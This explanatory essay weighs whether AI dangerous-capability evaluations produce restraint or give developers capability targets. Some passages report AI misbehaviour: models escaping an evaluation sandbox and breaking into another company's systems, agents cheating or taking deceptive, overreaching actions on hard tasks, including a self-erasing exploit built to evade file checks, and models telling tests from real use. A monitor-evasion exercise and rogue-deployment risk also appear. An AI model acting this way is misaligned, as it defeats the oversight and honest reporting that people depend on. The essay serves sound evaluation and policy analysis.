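# Whether measuring dangerous AI capabilities leads to restraint or to capability targets

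## How dangerous capabilities are measured

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems, helping someone make a biological weapon, or automating the research that produces stronger AI. Companies run these tests on their own models, usually before release. Governments and nonprofit groups run them too. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, draws on tests of more than 30 advanced systems over two years. These tests are separate from alignment evaluations, which measure what a model tends to do. Even a perfectly obedient model can still be dangerous if its user is malicious.

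*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023) is the best-known early statement of the plan behind the practice. Its 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes. They proposed that test results should inform decisions about training, release, security and what to tell outsiders, and that sufficiently worrying results should delay a training run or pause one already under way. Companies have since adopted versions of this plan in safety frameworks, which are published policies linking test results to safeguards and release decisions. Examples include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The frameworks set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company must add safeguards or limits. Law has begun to draw on the same approach.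 Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models describes a second framework, which the company keeps to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

People who accept that the tests work as measurements still disagree about their effects. Some think the findings make companies, governments and the public more careful. Others think the tests give developers a target, improve the methods for drawing out dangerous abilities, create demand for more capable systems, or make an irresponsible release look responsible. Both sides base their arguments on details of how the testing works.

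### From a threat to a verdict

An evaluation starts with a threat model, which describes who might do harm, how they might do it, and what stops them now. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, focuses mainly on what stops them. It says a skill becomes a dangerous capability when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm", and that the model should be compared with the tools a person already has. For example, a model that can explain uranium enrichment changes little for someone who has no centrifuges.

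OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows the remaining steps for biology. A model reaches the "High" threshold in OpenAI's framework if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. OpenAI hypothesizes that novices would mostly get stuck on hands-on laboratory technique and on working out why an experiment failed.

Testing a model by having novices make a pathogen would be unethical, so evaluators use proxy tasks, which are safer exercises that draw on the same skill. OpenAI uses four sets of laboratory questions. The largest has 322 questions on virology, each describing an experiment and listing four to ten statements about it. The model gets credit for a question only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. It is uncertain how well such questions predict success in a real laboratory. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) warns that proxies do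 not always predict real outcomes, especially when a person and a model work together. It proposes, as a minimum standard, that a proxy should account for more than a quarter of the variation in results on similar tasks (an out-of-sample R² above 0.25) before anyone extends the finding to dissimilar ones.

Evaluators then choose which version of the model to test. Companies train public versions to refuse dangerous requests, so a low score may reflect refusals rather than inability. Evaluators can instead test a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the safeguards, or correct the score for refusals. For the novice threshold, OpenAI counts each refusal as a success. This correction can change the result. On a set of 60 questions about the unwritten know-how of laboratory work, where the cutoff was 80%, Astra scored 63% before the correction and 90% after it.

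The evaluators then try to draw out the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. They use prompting, tools, more computing time, further training, and a scaffold, which is software around the model that lets it use tools and work through many steps.

A test score needs a point of comparison. On the virology questions, 36 human experts averaged 22.1%, and OpenAI set an "indicative threshold" of 31%, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile would score. Astra scored 55.78%. It also passed the threshold on two of the other three question sets, but on the fourth it scored 41% against a threshold of 54%. OpenAI treated Astra as High as a precaution, while noting that further laboratory studies might change the conclusion and that two of the tests may be close to saturation, the point at which models score so high that a test no longer separates them. Anthropic likewise finds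 it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether Mythos 5.1 passes its threshold for help with known weapons, and applies the safeguards anyway. So a model can beat the experts on a question set without anyone having shown that it crosses the capability threshold in the company's policy. No formula settles that from the scores, and the company that wants to release the model usually makes the judgement.

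### Benchmarks, experts and trials

The virology questions form an automated benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks make it easy to test and compare new models, but once the tasks are public, the answers can leak into training data. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks from known software flaws. Because OpenAI was concerned about leakage, it then built a private version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently.

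OpenAI also used expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe a model directly instead of scoring it on a fixed list. During this testing, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and chained them into working attacks. OpenAI concluded that the model met its "Critical" threshold. One way to meet that threshold is to be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. In an earlier announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI had said only that it "cannot rule out" this level of capability.

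Red-teaming can find things that no question set covers, though its results depend on which experts take part. Anthropic asked specialists to rate how much Mythos 5.1 helped them on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight equal to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

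Most benchmarks for AI research are now too easy to be informative. Anthropic's threshold is met if a model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically and automation is the probable cause. Recent models have beaten the best human results on many of the company's automated tasks, so it no longer gives those tasks much weight and did not run them for Mythos 5.1. It relies mainly on its staff's experience with the model and on internal measures of the pace of research. It also uses CoBench, in which the model receives a snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs and messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a fault that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a true replacement for its staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower. Outsiders can check only part of this assessment because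 the company redacts many of the internal measures from its public reports.

Uplift studies, which compare people who have an AI model with people who do not, come closest to answering the question in the threat model. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put 153 novices in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Half had only the internet. The other half also had the leading models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Together, the tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, against 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group got further through the intermediate steps. A pooled estimate made after the fact put its success on a typical task at about 1.4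 times that of the internet group, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The models in the trial had strong scores on biology benchmarks, so it is good evidence that a benchmark can overstate practical help. It is weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Results also vary with the task. When the UK AI Security Institute had non-experts write a protocol for recovering a virus, those with a model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one as those with only the internet. Writing a protocol and carrying it out are different skills, so a proxy test can measure one without measuring the other.

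### Why a score depends on the effort behind it

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) shows how much a model's measured ability can depend on its scaffold, the software built around it. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real programming problems from public software projects, GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the problems with an early scaffold based on retrieving relevant text and 28.3% with a later one called CodeR. OpenAI concluded that a risk assessment has to allow for improvements that outsiders might add after release.

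Scaffolds may matter less now than they did then. The UK AI Security Institute found that the advantage of the best scaffolds on programming tasks peaked in late 2024 and has since narrowed, though it could not tell whether the narrowing would last. More computing time can also raise a model's score. For *More compute, more capability*, the institute varied the number of tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) that a model could use on each hacking task. It rated tasks by how long they would take a skilled human, and measured a model's ability as the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. For the most advanced models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from roughly 2 hours to 14. If a model's score is still rising when the test reaches its largest budget, the result is only a minimum estimate of the model's ability.

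Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that, in general, testing can show that a model has an ability but never that it lacks one, because there is no principled way to know that elicitation was good enough. OpenAI likewise calls its results for Astra "a lower bound". The problem is easier to handle for misuse by people, because evaluators only have to elicit more from the model than likely attackers would, but this requires estimating how hard those attackers will try. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined a framework that promised to use prompting, further training and tools to avoid underestimating a model, and found no link in it between those methods and the efforts of any particular attacker.

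Weak elicitation therefore understates danger, and the natural response is to put more work into it. That work produces prompts that succeed, better scaffolds, data for further training, and knowledge of which methods suit which tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such methods improved performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. It also calls for shared elicitation practices across the safety and security communities and the "broader capabilities communities", meaning people who work on making models more able. Shevlane and colleagues warned early on that a bad actor could reuse elicitation techniques on similar models, and that other developers could train on the test sets. Evaluators can keep their methods secret, though this makes their results harder for others to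 check, and they still have to find out how to reach the upper range of a model's ability before they can measure it.

### Restraint and optimization targets

Restraint here means a burdensome limit on training, release, access or use that a developer or government would not otherwise have accepted. It has four grades of severity, and OpenAI's handling of Astra in 2026 includes an example of each.

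1. *Added safeguards.* The company releases the model with refusal training, filters or monitoring. OpenAI expected Astra's protections to interrupt some legitimate work, which is a real cost, if a modest one.
2. *Limited access.* Only some users get the dangerous ability. Astra's advanced hacking functions went first to a small group of testers, much as Anthropic had released Claude Mythos Preview in April to only a limited group of defenders.
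3. *Withheld release.* The company postpones the model or never releases it. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened and tested protections.
4. *Slowed training.* The company stops, shrinks or postpones the work that would produce a stronger model. OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks, and held back some larger runs for longer.

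The pause followed a July 2026 incident in which other OpenAI models, during an internal hacking evaluation, escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Attributing the pause to measurement therefore takes care, because the incident happened during an evaluation but no score prompted the pause.

To conclude that a test led to restraint, one would want to see that the developer imposed a limit after the result, that it lost money, time or users by doing so, and that nothing else explains the limit better, such as an unfinished product, a shortage of computing power or a legal duty. A rule written before the result strengthens the case because it shows what the developer had committed to do. So does a comparison with a similar model that scored lower and was released without the limit.

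An optimization target is a score that developers deliberately try to raise. A rising score alone doesn't show that developers targeted it, because a generally better model does better on most tests. Stronger evidence would be training tasks built to resemble the test, an internal goal to raise the score, or smaller gains on a held-out test, whose tasks and answers developers have never had. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, tested Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic and found that it did strikingly well on a constrained version of a public AI research contest. METR thought it plausible that training had been "specifically optimized" for similar tasks. The model stayed below expert level on two other tests, of open-ended research and conceptual argument. Targeting would likely produce this pattern, but models' abilities are uneven enough that it could also appear without targeting.

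A test can produce restraint and become a target at the same time. OpenAI prepared SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up set of 500 SWE-bench programming problems, partly to track a risk category in its safety framework, and the set later became a standard measure of coding ability. Results from ExploitBench and its private successor helped persuade OpenAI that Astra needed stronger protections, and once published, they also let every rival see what a leading model could do. The same score can lead one company to delay a release and others to train their models to match it. Evidence of one effect therefore doesn't rule out the other, and comparing the size of the two effects is harder than finding either one.

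## The case that measurement makes people more careful

The fullest argument for publishing what evaluators learn comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, set up the evaluation team that became METR in December 2023. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, argued that such information "significantly reduces" the risk from powerful AI, even though it may also draw more investment into the field. By information he meant test tasks, results and descriptions of what models do well and badly. He also included small improvements in the design of agents, where evaluators couldn't easily separate these from the results. (An agent is a language model together with its scaffold.)

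He was thinking mainly of AI takeover, in which AI systems gain power that people never meant them to have. He had a stake in the answer, because he had encouraged the team to do this work. He replied that he had encouraged it because he already held the view.

### Who learns what from a published result

A company that underestimates its model will probably protect it too little. For example, its spending on security depends on how much damage it thinks a stolen model could do. Even a company that tries to be careful can fail if it wrongly believes that its model can't tell a test from real use, or can't get around human control. Christiano expected governments, too, to respond mostly to demonstrated capabilities, unless a major "warning shot" came first, such as an AI system taking over a data centre. He also thought clear results would make reckless policies harder to defend.

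The same results can speed up AI progress. People who had underestimated the models may invest more, and researchers who see where models fail may learn what to fix. Christiano accepted both effects but thought them smaller than the gain in caution, largely because people who build language models already have a strong feel for their abilities, so published results mostly inform everyone else. By 2023, many people in the industry were also scaling up as fast as they could and running into limits on computing power, money and trained scientists. More enthusiasm would therefore add little speed, while policy seemed to depend more on clarity and agreement.

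He also doubted that evaluators would reveal much that others wouldn't soon find. Within two months of GPT-3's release in 2020, several people independently discovered chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

### The price of a day

Christiano used the idea of an overhang, a stock of easy improvements that nobody has made yet, to work out how much harm publishing would do if it did speed up progress. In 2023 companies were spending billions on larger language models and, he supposed, far less on turning them into agents. Someone would eventually make the easy improvements, probably in a rush once agents became profitable. Making them early would use them up, so later progress would be slower.

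Let *c* be the fraction of a day that comes back later for each day by which progress speeds up now. Let *v* be the value of a later day compared with a present one, for people preparing for the risk. Speeding up by one day costs one present day and returns *c* later days, each worth *v*. The net value, in present days, is

*cv* − 1

Christiano guessed that *c* was 0.5 for improvements in agents. He put *v* at about 2, because he expected safety research to grow a great deal once systems became risky, and researchers to learn more from systems closer to the dangerous ones. With those numbers, 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, so the acceleration does neither good nor harm.

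The result of zero is sensitive to both estimates. Christiano was sympathetic to any value of *c* from 0 to 0.9, which with *v* at 2 gives results from −1 (a whole day lost) to +0.8. The sign changes at *c* = 0.5, which was his guess. He also thought *v* might be well above 2, particularly for policy work. The table adds a lower and a higher value of *v* for comparison.

| Fraction returned (*c*) | *v* = 1 | *v* = 2 | *v* = 4 |
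|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

In general the break-even point is *c* = 1/*v*. If *c* is zero, no value of *v* is high enough to break even. The value of *c* can also be negative. Christiano pointed out that *c* must average zero across all kinds of progress, because speeding everything up by a day brings powerful AI exactly one day closer. Neglected kinds of work have a higher *c* than crowded ones. He thought *c* was probably above zero for software and well below zero for computing hardware.

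So the arithmetic shows at most that one of the harms of publishing may be small, not that publishing is good overall. Christiano's case for publishing rests on a separate estimate, that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities are 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from acceleration. He called this a "wild guess", and it builds on another judgement made without data, that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut risk by tens of percent. The ratio is mainly useful for showing how confident he was. If he had overstated the benefits fivefold relative to the harm, publishing would still do at least as much good as harm.

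### How the premises have held up

Christiano was relaxed about agents partly because he expected them to be fairly safe. The agents of 2023 broke tasks into steps that a person could read, and chose each step by predicting what a person would approve of. They didn't need a measurable goal, so there was little opportunity for reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developer wanted. Christiano thought agents could reach human-level usefulness "before we start seeing any serious form of reward hacking".

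Companies increasingly trained models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, often ones that software can check. Cheating became common while agents could still handle only fairly short jobs. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes "many cases of the model cheating" in its tests of GPT-5. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, METR's David Rein puts that model's time horizon at about two and a quarter hours. This means that the model succeeds 50% of the time on tasks that take a skilled human that long. The UK AI Security Institute's similar measure uses a success rate of 80%.

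By spring 2026, agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that on hard tasks they "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to finish the work or appear to have finished it. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, by the campaign group Secure AI Now, cites METR's figure that 16% of successful runs on the hardest evaluation tasks involved cheating. One agent designed an exploit that would erase itself after running, so that file checks would miss it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent taking similarly extreme steps to gain long-term power.

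Christiano's belief that people would be able to read what agents were doing has held up better. METR found that the most advanced models still needed to reason in natural language on hard tasks, and that monitoring this reasoning was therefore likely to work. Models may not keep reasoning this way. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that ordinary English is unlikely to be the most efficient language for a model to think in. She said that training that rewards only the right final answer pushes the model away from English, and that she had already seen strange shorthand in published samples from OpenAI's o1.

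So agents have turned out less safe than Christiano expected, which weakens his reasons for not minding if they improve sooner. This also gives evaluators more to warn about, and METR discovered some of the cheating while measuring capabilities.

There is also support for his worry that developers would overrate their precautions. METR's *Notes* describe a November 2026 experiment in which researchers examined 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. They found that recent models increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because the environment looks fake. A company that didn't know this would trust a model's good behaviour during testing too much. Earlier that year, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. METR thought current models would find this very hard to do, because monitoring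 the researcher's own notes would have revealed the plan almost at once.

On policy, the exception Christiano allowed for has become important. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was a warning shot of roughly the kind he described. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that Senator Josh Hawley then sent OpenAI 16 questions ahead of a planned Senate investigation. Evaluators helped explain the incident. METR's *Updates* include written testimony about it to the Senate from METR's president. This is a smaller role than Christiano had in mind for measurement, since the incident, not a test result, got the senators' attention. Michael Dickens was more pessimistic in his reply to Guthmann's *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?* (2026), arguing that people with real power ignore alarming results.

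The claim that enthusiasm was close to its useful limit now looks weak. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. Companies can use more revenue to buy more computing power. There was evidently far more room for investment than Christiano's argument suggests, though customers may have paid for useful products without ever looking at a test result.

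His claim that outsiders would learn the most was better supported. According to Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, METR's chart of rising time horizons is a key reference for the *International AI Safety Report*. The chart was also used in the AI 2027 forecast, which reached millions of people, including the US Vice President, according to *The “Length” of “Horizons”*. But the chart may not have informed them well. Critics such as Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, think the underlying benchmark isn't designed well enough to justify how much people rely on it. The outsiders who see such a chart also include investors, who may draw a different lesson from it.

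### Whether anyone can estimate *c*

Measuring *c* directly would require knowing when powerful AI would have arrived if some earlier advance had come a day later. Nobody can observe that, so the closest evidence is the shape of the trend.

METR's time horizons doubled about every seven months across models going back to 2019, but about every four months from 2024 onward. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's 2026 update, puts this growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing budgets. Such a slowdown would look a lot like Christiano's payback, with a neglected method producing a burst of progress and then running out of easy gains.

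But the curve would bend in the same way if companies ran short of money or chips, whatever the value of *c*. Rein is cautious even about the trend. He calls fitting separate lines to 10 or 15 data points "pretty sketchy" and notes that exponential growth in spending might be the whole cause. METR's economists have modelled whether AI's contribution to AI research could become self-sustaining, and looked for an acceleration in public records of discoveries in mathematics, algorithms and computer security. Such work might one day narrow the range of plausible values for *c*. Christiano's estimate seems to be the only one published so far.

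It is easier to judge which way the two quantities have moved. Christiano's value of 0.5 for *c* depended on agents being neglected. In 2026 agents do significant engineering work inside the leading companies, and by his reasoning *c* should be lower in a busier field. Because *v* compares later days with present ones, it should fall as the present becomes part of the critical period, unless most of the increase he expected is still to come. With illustrative values of 0.25 for *c* and 1.5 for *v*, the net value would be −0.625, a loss of more than half a day for each day of acceleration. The calculation came to zero in 2023 but is probably negative today. If so, the case for publishing depends almost entirely on how much good the information does.

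### Weapons knowledge and research ability

Christiano wrote about language model agents in general, and his argument applies unevenly to the different things that evaluators now test.

Raising a model's score on a test of weapons knowledge, such as a set of virology questions, doesn't make a company's next model much easier to build, so the test speeds up AI development only a little and the formula hardly matters. The main danger is that results and methods may help someone who wants to cause harm. Here the point about audiences counts against measurement, because would-be attackers are outsiders too. But a company can respond to a worrying result fairly cheaply, by blocking dangerous biology and selling the rest of the model's abilities as before.

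Tests of AI research ability measure the skill that speeds up AI progress. Rein says that METR's greatest concern is a rapid acceleration once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. If a published test helps companies reach that point sooner, it uses up days in the period when Christiano thought they would be most valuable. Earlier automation could also bring further advances forward, so that none of this time is regained and *c* is negative. Rein allows that shortages of computing power and data might prevent this, however much research labour AI supplies. A company would also have to give up more in response to a worrying result, because a filter on customers' questions wouldn't protect it. It would have to limit its own use of the model or slow its research.

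But outsiders know least about this automation, because it happens inside companies. Barnes doesn't want an "arbitrarily large" gap between what companies have internally and what anyone else has overseen. She wants companies to assess the risk before they commit to a big training run. She also suggested, as "a bit of a hot take", that testing before release could do harm if the delay keeps the public from finding out how dangerous a model is.

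Even insiders may not know what AI can do until someone measures it. In a METR trial, AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down by about 20% on average, and the developers badly misjudged the effect. That result also shows that measurement doesn't always make AI look more impressive. METR (2026) raised a similar problem in its review of Anthropic's February risk report, which used a staff survey in its assessment of automated research. METR found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the survey's sample size and framing, and wrote that the argument overlooked how much research might speed up before AI fully automated it.

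The need for information and the risk of producing it are therefore both highest for AI research. Measuring something other than test performance might reduce that risk. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that the existing data come mostly from benchmarks, which may not reflect how much research AI automates in practice or whether that automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. Outsiders would learn a good deal from figures on how far a company relies on AI in its own research, and publishing those figures would give developers no new tasks to train on.

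### What evaluators say now

METR's stated reasons for its work remain close to Christiano's. In AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), Barnes described its mission as making sure that dangerous AI doesn't take the world by surprise. *About METR* now lists two ways things could go wrong, which are that decision-makers might not see the danger, or that some might see it and fail to coordinate. A published test result helps most directly with the first problem, and it can help with the second if companies or governments have agreed in advance what they will do at a given level of capability. In its 2025 comments on the US government's AI Action Plan, METR asked officials to measure how far leading developers had automated their research, and to consider requiring stronger security above a capability threshold.

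METR (2025) also gives a practical reason for writing short public summaries, even though it thinks they are bound to be somewhat inaccurate. If it didn't write them, people with less context probably would, and with less care. This argument applies best to findings that will become public anyway, and is weaker for results that nobody else would have produced.

Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a METR statement that describes the group as struggling to run all the assessments that companies and governments want. These requests show interest, but a company can ask for an assessment without intending to accept a limit.

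Rein isn't sure how long capability measurement will stay useful for judging risk. Once AI systems can do AI research very well, another high score adds little information about risk, and the question becomes whether people can monitor and control them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, starts to address that question. It concluded that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation. To reach that conclusion, METR needed access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with information the companies hadn't made public.

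## The case that measurement gives developers something to aim at

Christiano treated faster AI progress as a small drawback, worth accepting for better information. Some other people in AI safety think the drawback is larger, because a test that shows what a model can't yet do also gives the model's developer something to work on.

Mckernon (2023), in *Improving the safety of AI evals*, lists six risks of evaluating AI, including that evaluations "may provide optimization targets that increase capabilities". According to the post, testing produces feedback and examples of success and failure, which people, or the AI itself, could use to improve the model. The post sets out the ideas of Justin Shovelain for the research group Convergence Analysis.

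A commenter on the forum LessWrong made a blunter version of the argument in response to Håvard Ihle's post *Introducing the WeirdML Benchmark*. WeirdML tests how well language models can write programs that solve small, unusual machine-learning problems, such as putting the shuffled pieces of a picture back in order. The commenter called it "a capabilities game" and wrote that it "helps cause the thing it forecasts", citing as a precedent ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs with a leaderboard on which teams showed off their learning algorithms. The commenter argued that each new chart gives teams another number to raise and brag about, which helps them get funding. Ihle replied that people outside the main companies need a clear picture of what models can do. He also admitted that he had probably tried to make the benchmark look "cool and impressive" in a way that didn't serve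 that purpose.

Mckernon gives the example of OpenAI testing GPT-3 on translation. Developers already wanted models to be good at translation and image recognition, so neither example establishes whether they would also treat a test of weapons knowledge as a target.

### Three routes from a test to a stronger model

The worry combines three claims, and any of them could be true without the others.

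A published test focuses developers' effort. Ravi, in *Scattered thoughts evals*, describes a benchmark as a way to organize a complaint about current models, and thinks developers respond most when customers will use the score to choose between products. Calling something a safety test doesn't prevent this. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that people have historically used benchmarks to maximize capability, whereas a safety benchmark may rank GPT-5 below GPT-2 because only GPT-5 can produce weapon designs. But the score is the same whether people read it as capability or as danger, so a developer can still treat a high result as an achievement.

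Some also argue that elicitation research improves performance for everyone who learns the methods. Mckernon calls evaluations "implicitly additive" because evaluators supply new prompts, tools and infrastructure, and so build a more capable system than the one they set out to test. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that some research on assessing dangerous capabilities is in competitors' mutual interest, but makes an exception for methods that elicit more dangerous capabilities from a system, which "could be sensitive to share".

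The remaining claim is that alarming results attract people who want the capability. Ajeya Cotra, who was then planning grants for AI measurement at the funder Open Philanthropy, acknowledged that her programme might reveal commercial uses and "spark more investment".

Precautions against one of these effects may do nothing about another. Keeping the tasks secret stops developers from training on them, but a striking score can still attract investors. Publishing nothing prevents both, though the evaluators still learn how to get better performance from the model.

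Estimates of the total effect are guesses. Mckernon quotes Akash (2023), *How evals might (or might not) prevent catastrophic risks from AI*, on how evaluations could accelerate capabilities. Insights could leak from evaluators to companies, or company researchers could find improvements while studying how the tests work. Akash put the chance that evaluations would fail by meaningfully accelerating capabilities at only about 2%, compared with about 18% for companies learning to pass the tests without fixing the underlying problems and about 20% for alarming results failing to produce caution or even reducing it. Akash called these numbers wild guesses, and each assumes that the earlier steps in the plan went well.

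*Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs to study LLM capabilities* (Cotra, 2023) reports on a survey of 47 senior people in AI safety about whether Cotra should go ahead with her grants. She told them she expected the work to bring superhuman AI sooner but thought the benefits were larger. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned that way, four had no idea and one leaned negative. Cotra chose the recipients herself, and Christiano was among those who answered, so the survey isn't an independent check on his view. The replies do suggest that the disagreement is mostly about how large the acceleration would be. One supporter, Oliver Habryka, said his answer depended on what the grants would fund. He thought a $5 million run training leading models on a wide range of games would be bad, but that further training of existing models for under $1 million was probably fine.

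### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. In AI, the consequences depend on how training on a test changes the model.

A model's benchmark score sometimes rises without its ability improving. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, shows how this could happen. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* (bohaska, 2025) reports that the company FutureHouse found published research directly contradicting 29% of the official answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions. The benchmark's makers later checked a similar subset themselves and put the figure at about 18%. Question writers had to show that leading models got their questions wrong, but reviewers didn't have to verify an answer fully if that would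 take more than five minutes. One official answer names oganesson as the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, although scientists have only ever made five atoms of it and expect it to be a solid. A model trained to give every official answer would learn mistakes like this one, and its score would overstate its knowledge. *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?* (Heiner, 2026) describes the commercial version of this problem, in which a company trains towards benchmarks and users notice no improvement.

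In other cases, training on the test raises both the score and the ability it measures, so the measurement stays accurate and the model becomes more dangerous.

Critics of benchmarks often complain both that training on them inflates scores and that it makes models more dangerous. These complaints conflict, because training adds danger only to the extent that it does more than inflate the score, and to that extent the score is still informative. A commenter on bohaska's post described a possibility in between, in which the questions teach a model nothing useful but researchers use the score to find by trial and error which training methods work best. The test can't serve that purpose either if models simply memorize the public answers.

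*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put models and benchmarks on a single scale of capability, then compared estimates from benchmarks that companies had optimized for with estimates from other benchmarks. Models looked only 0.12 units more capable on average on the optimized-for benchmarks, a difference the paper describes as small. This is some evidence that scores on heavily targeted benchmarks aren't mostly inflated. The result doesn't show whether the targeting caused the gains, because the gap would also be small if general progress had raised both sets of scores together. It also concerns benchmarks in general, and tests of dangerous capabilities could behave differently.

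A company may also want a low score on a danger test if a high one would delay a release. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 describes running the same alignment tests on many snapshots of a model and using the results to guide its training. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist criticized this process because it makes the released model almost certain to pass, so passing is weak evidence that the model is aligned. A developer could spoil a danger test in the same way by adjusting a model until it scored below the threshold.

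### When a danger test should become a target

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to aim at a new test. Let *p* be what each further point on the test is worth to the developer, and *r* the number of points it could still gain. Let *k* be the cost of running and scoring the test often enough to guide training, and *b* the net return from the best target the developer already has. Aiming at the new test pays if

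*pr* − *k* > *b*

Each term corresponds to a condition. First, the ability must have buyers, or *p* will be low. A high score can also be useful as advertising, but mainly when customers care about what the test measures.

Second, the test must be cheap to run and easy to score automatically, which keeps *k* low. A developer may need thousands of scored attempts to guide training, and experts can't grade them all. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* welcomes newer evaluations set in the real world, "where success cannot be neatly specified or automatically graded". Without automatic grading, these evaluations are slow and expensive to run, and they should also be hard to train on.

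Third, there must be room to improve. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* estimates that models took about two years to saturate GPQA, a set of difficult science questions made in late 2023. According to The Glitchatorio, an AI podcast, most of the main benchmarks became saturated between late 2025 and mid-2026. But evaluators keep creating more room. Open Philanthropy asked for harder tests of abilities relevant to global catastrophes partly because existing ones, such as the biology benchmark LAB-Bench, were at or near saturation. Ngo (2024), in *Twitter thread on AI safety evals*, recommends tests that register improvement across several orders of magnitude, instead of a single pass mark. Such a test gives earlier and more useful warnings, and stays usable as a target for longer.

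Fourth, developers must not already have an equally good target. If they do, the new test could become popular without adding much progress. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) searched widely used benchmarks for questions about the capabilities that worry EU regulators. It found 31 questions on offensive hacking, 17 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and none on AI research. By that count, a new danger test would fill a gap. However, the count covers general question sets such as MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam, and developers can also aim at programming benchmarks, private tests and their own customers' requests.

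The inequality implies that even a free test isn't worth aiming at if nobody wants the ability or there is nothing left to gain. It also implies that a very valuable ability can justify an expensive test. The value of *p* can be negative when a higher score would oblige the company to add safeguards or delay a release.

Applied to three tests described earlier, the conditions give different predictions.

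| | SWE-bench Verified (programming) | ExploitBench (hacking) | Virology questions (biological weapons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers | Many | Some, mainly defenders | Few for weapons, more for ordinary laboratory help |
| Cheap automatic scoring | Yes, by running the code | Yes, but in a secure environment | Yes, with an answer key |
| Room to improve | A lot in 2024 | None for the best model | Some, since Astra scored 55.78% |
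| Equally good target | The original SWE-bench, with flawed problems | Few public ones | General biology tests |
| Prediction | Strong target | Target until saturated | Weak target |

SWE-bench Verified meets the conditions best, but it may still have contributed little to progress. Companies selling coding tools had good reason to improve them anyway, and the benchmark may mainly have influenced which programming problems they worked on.

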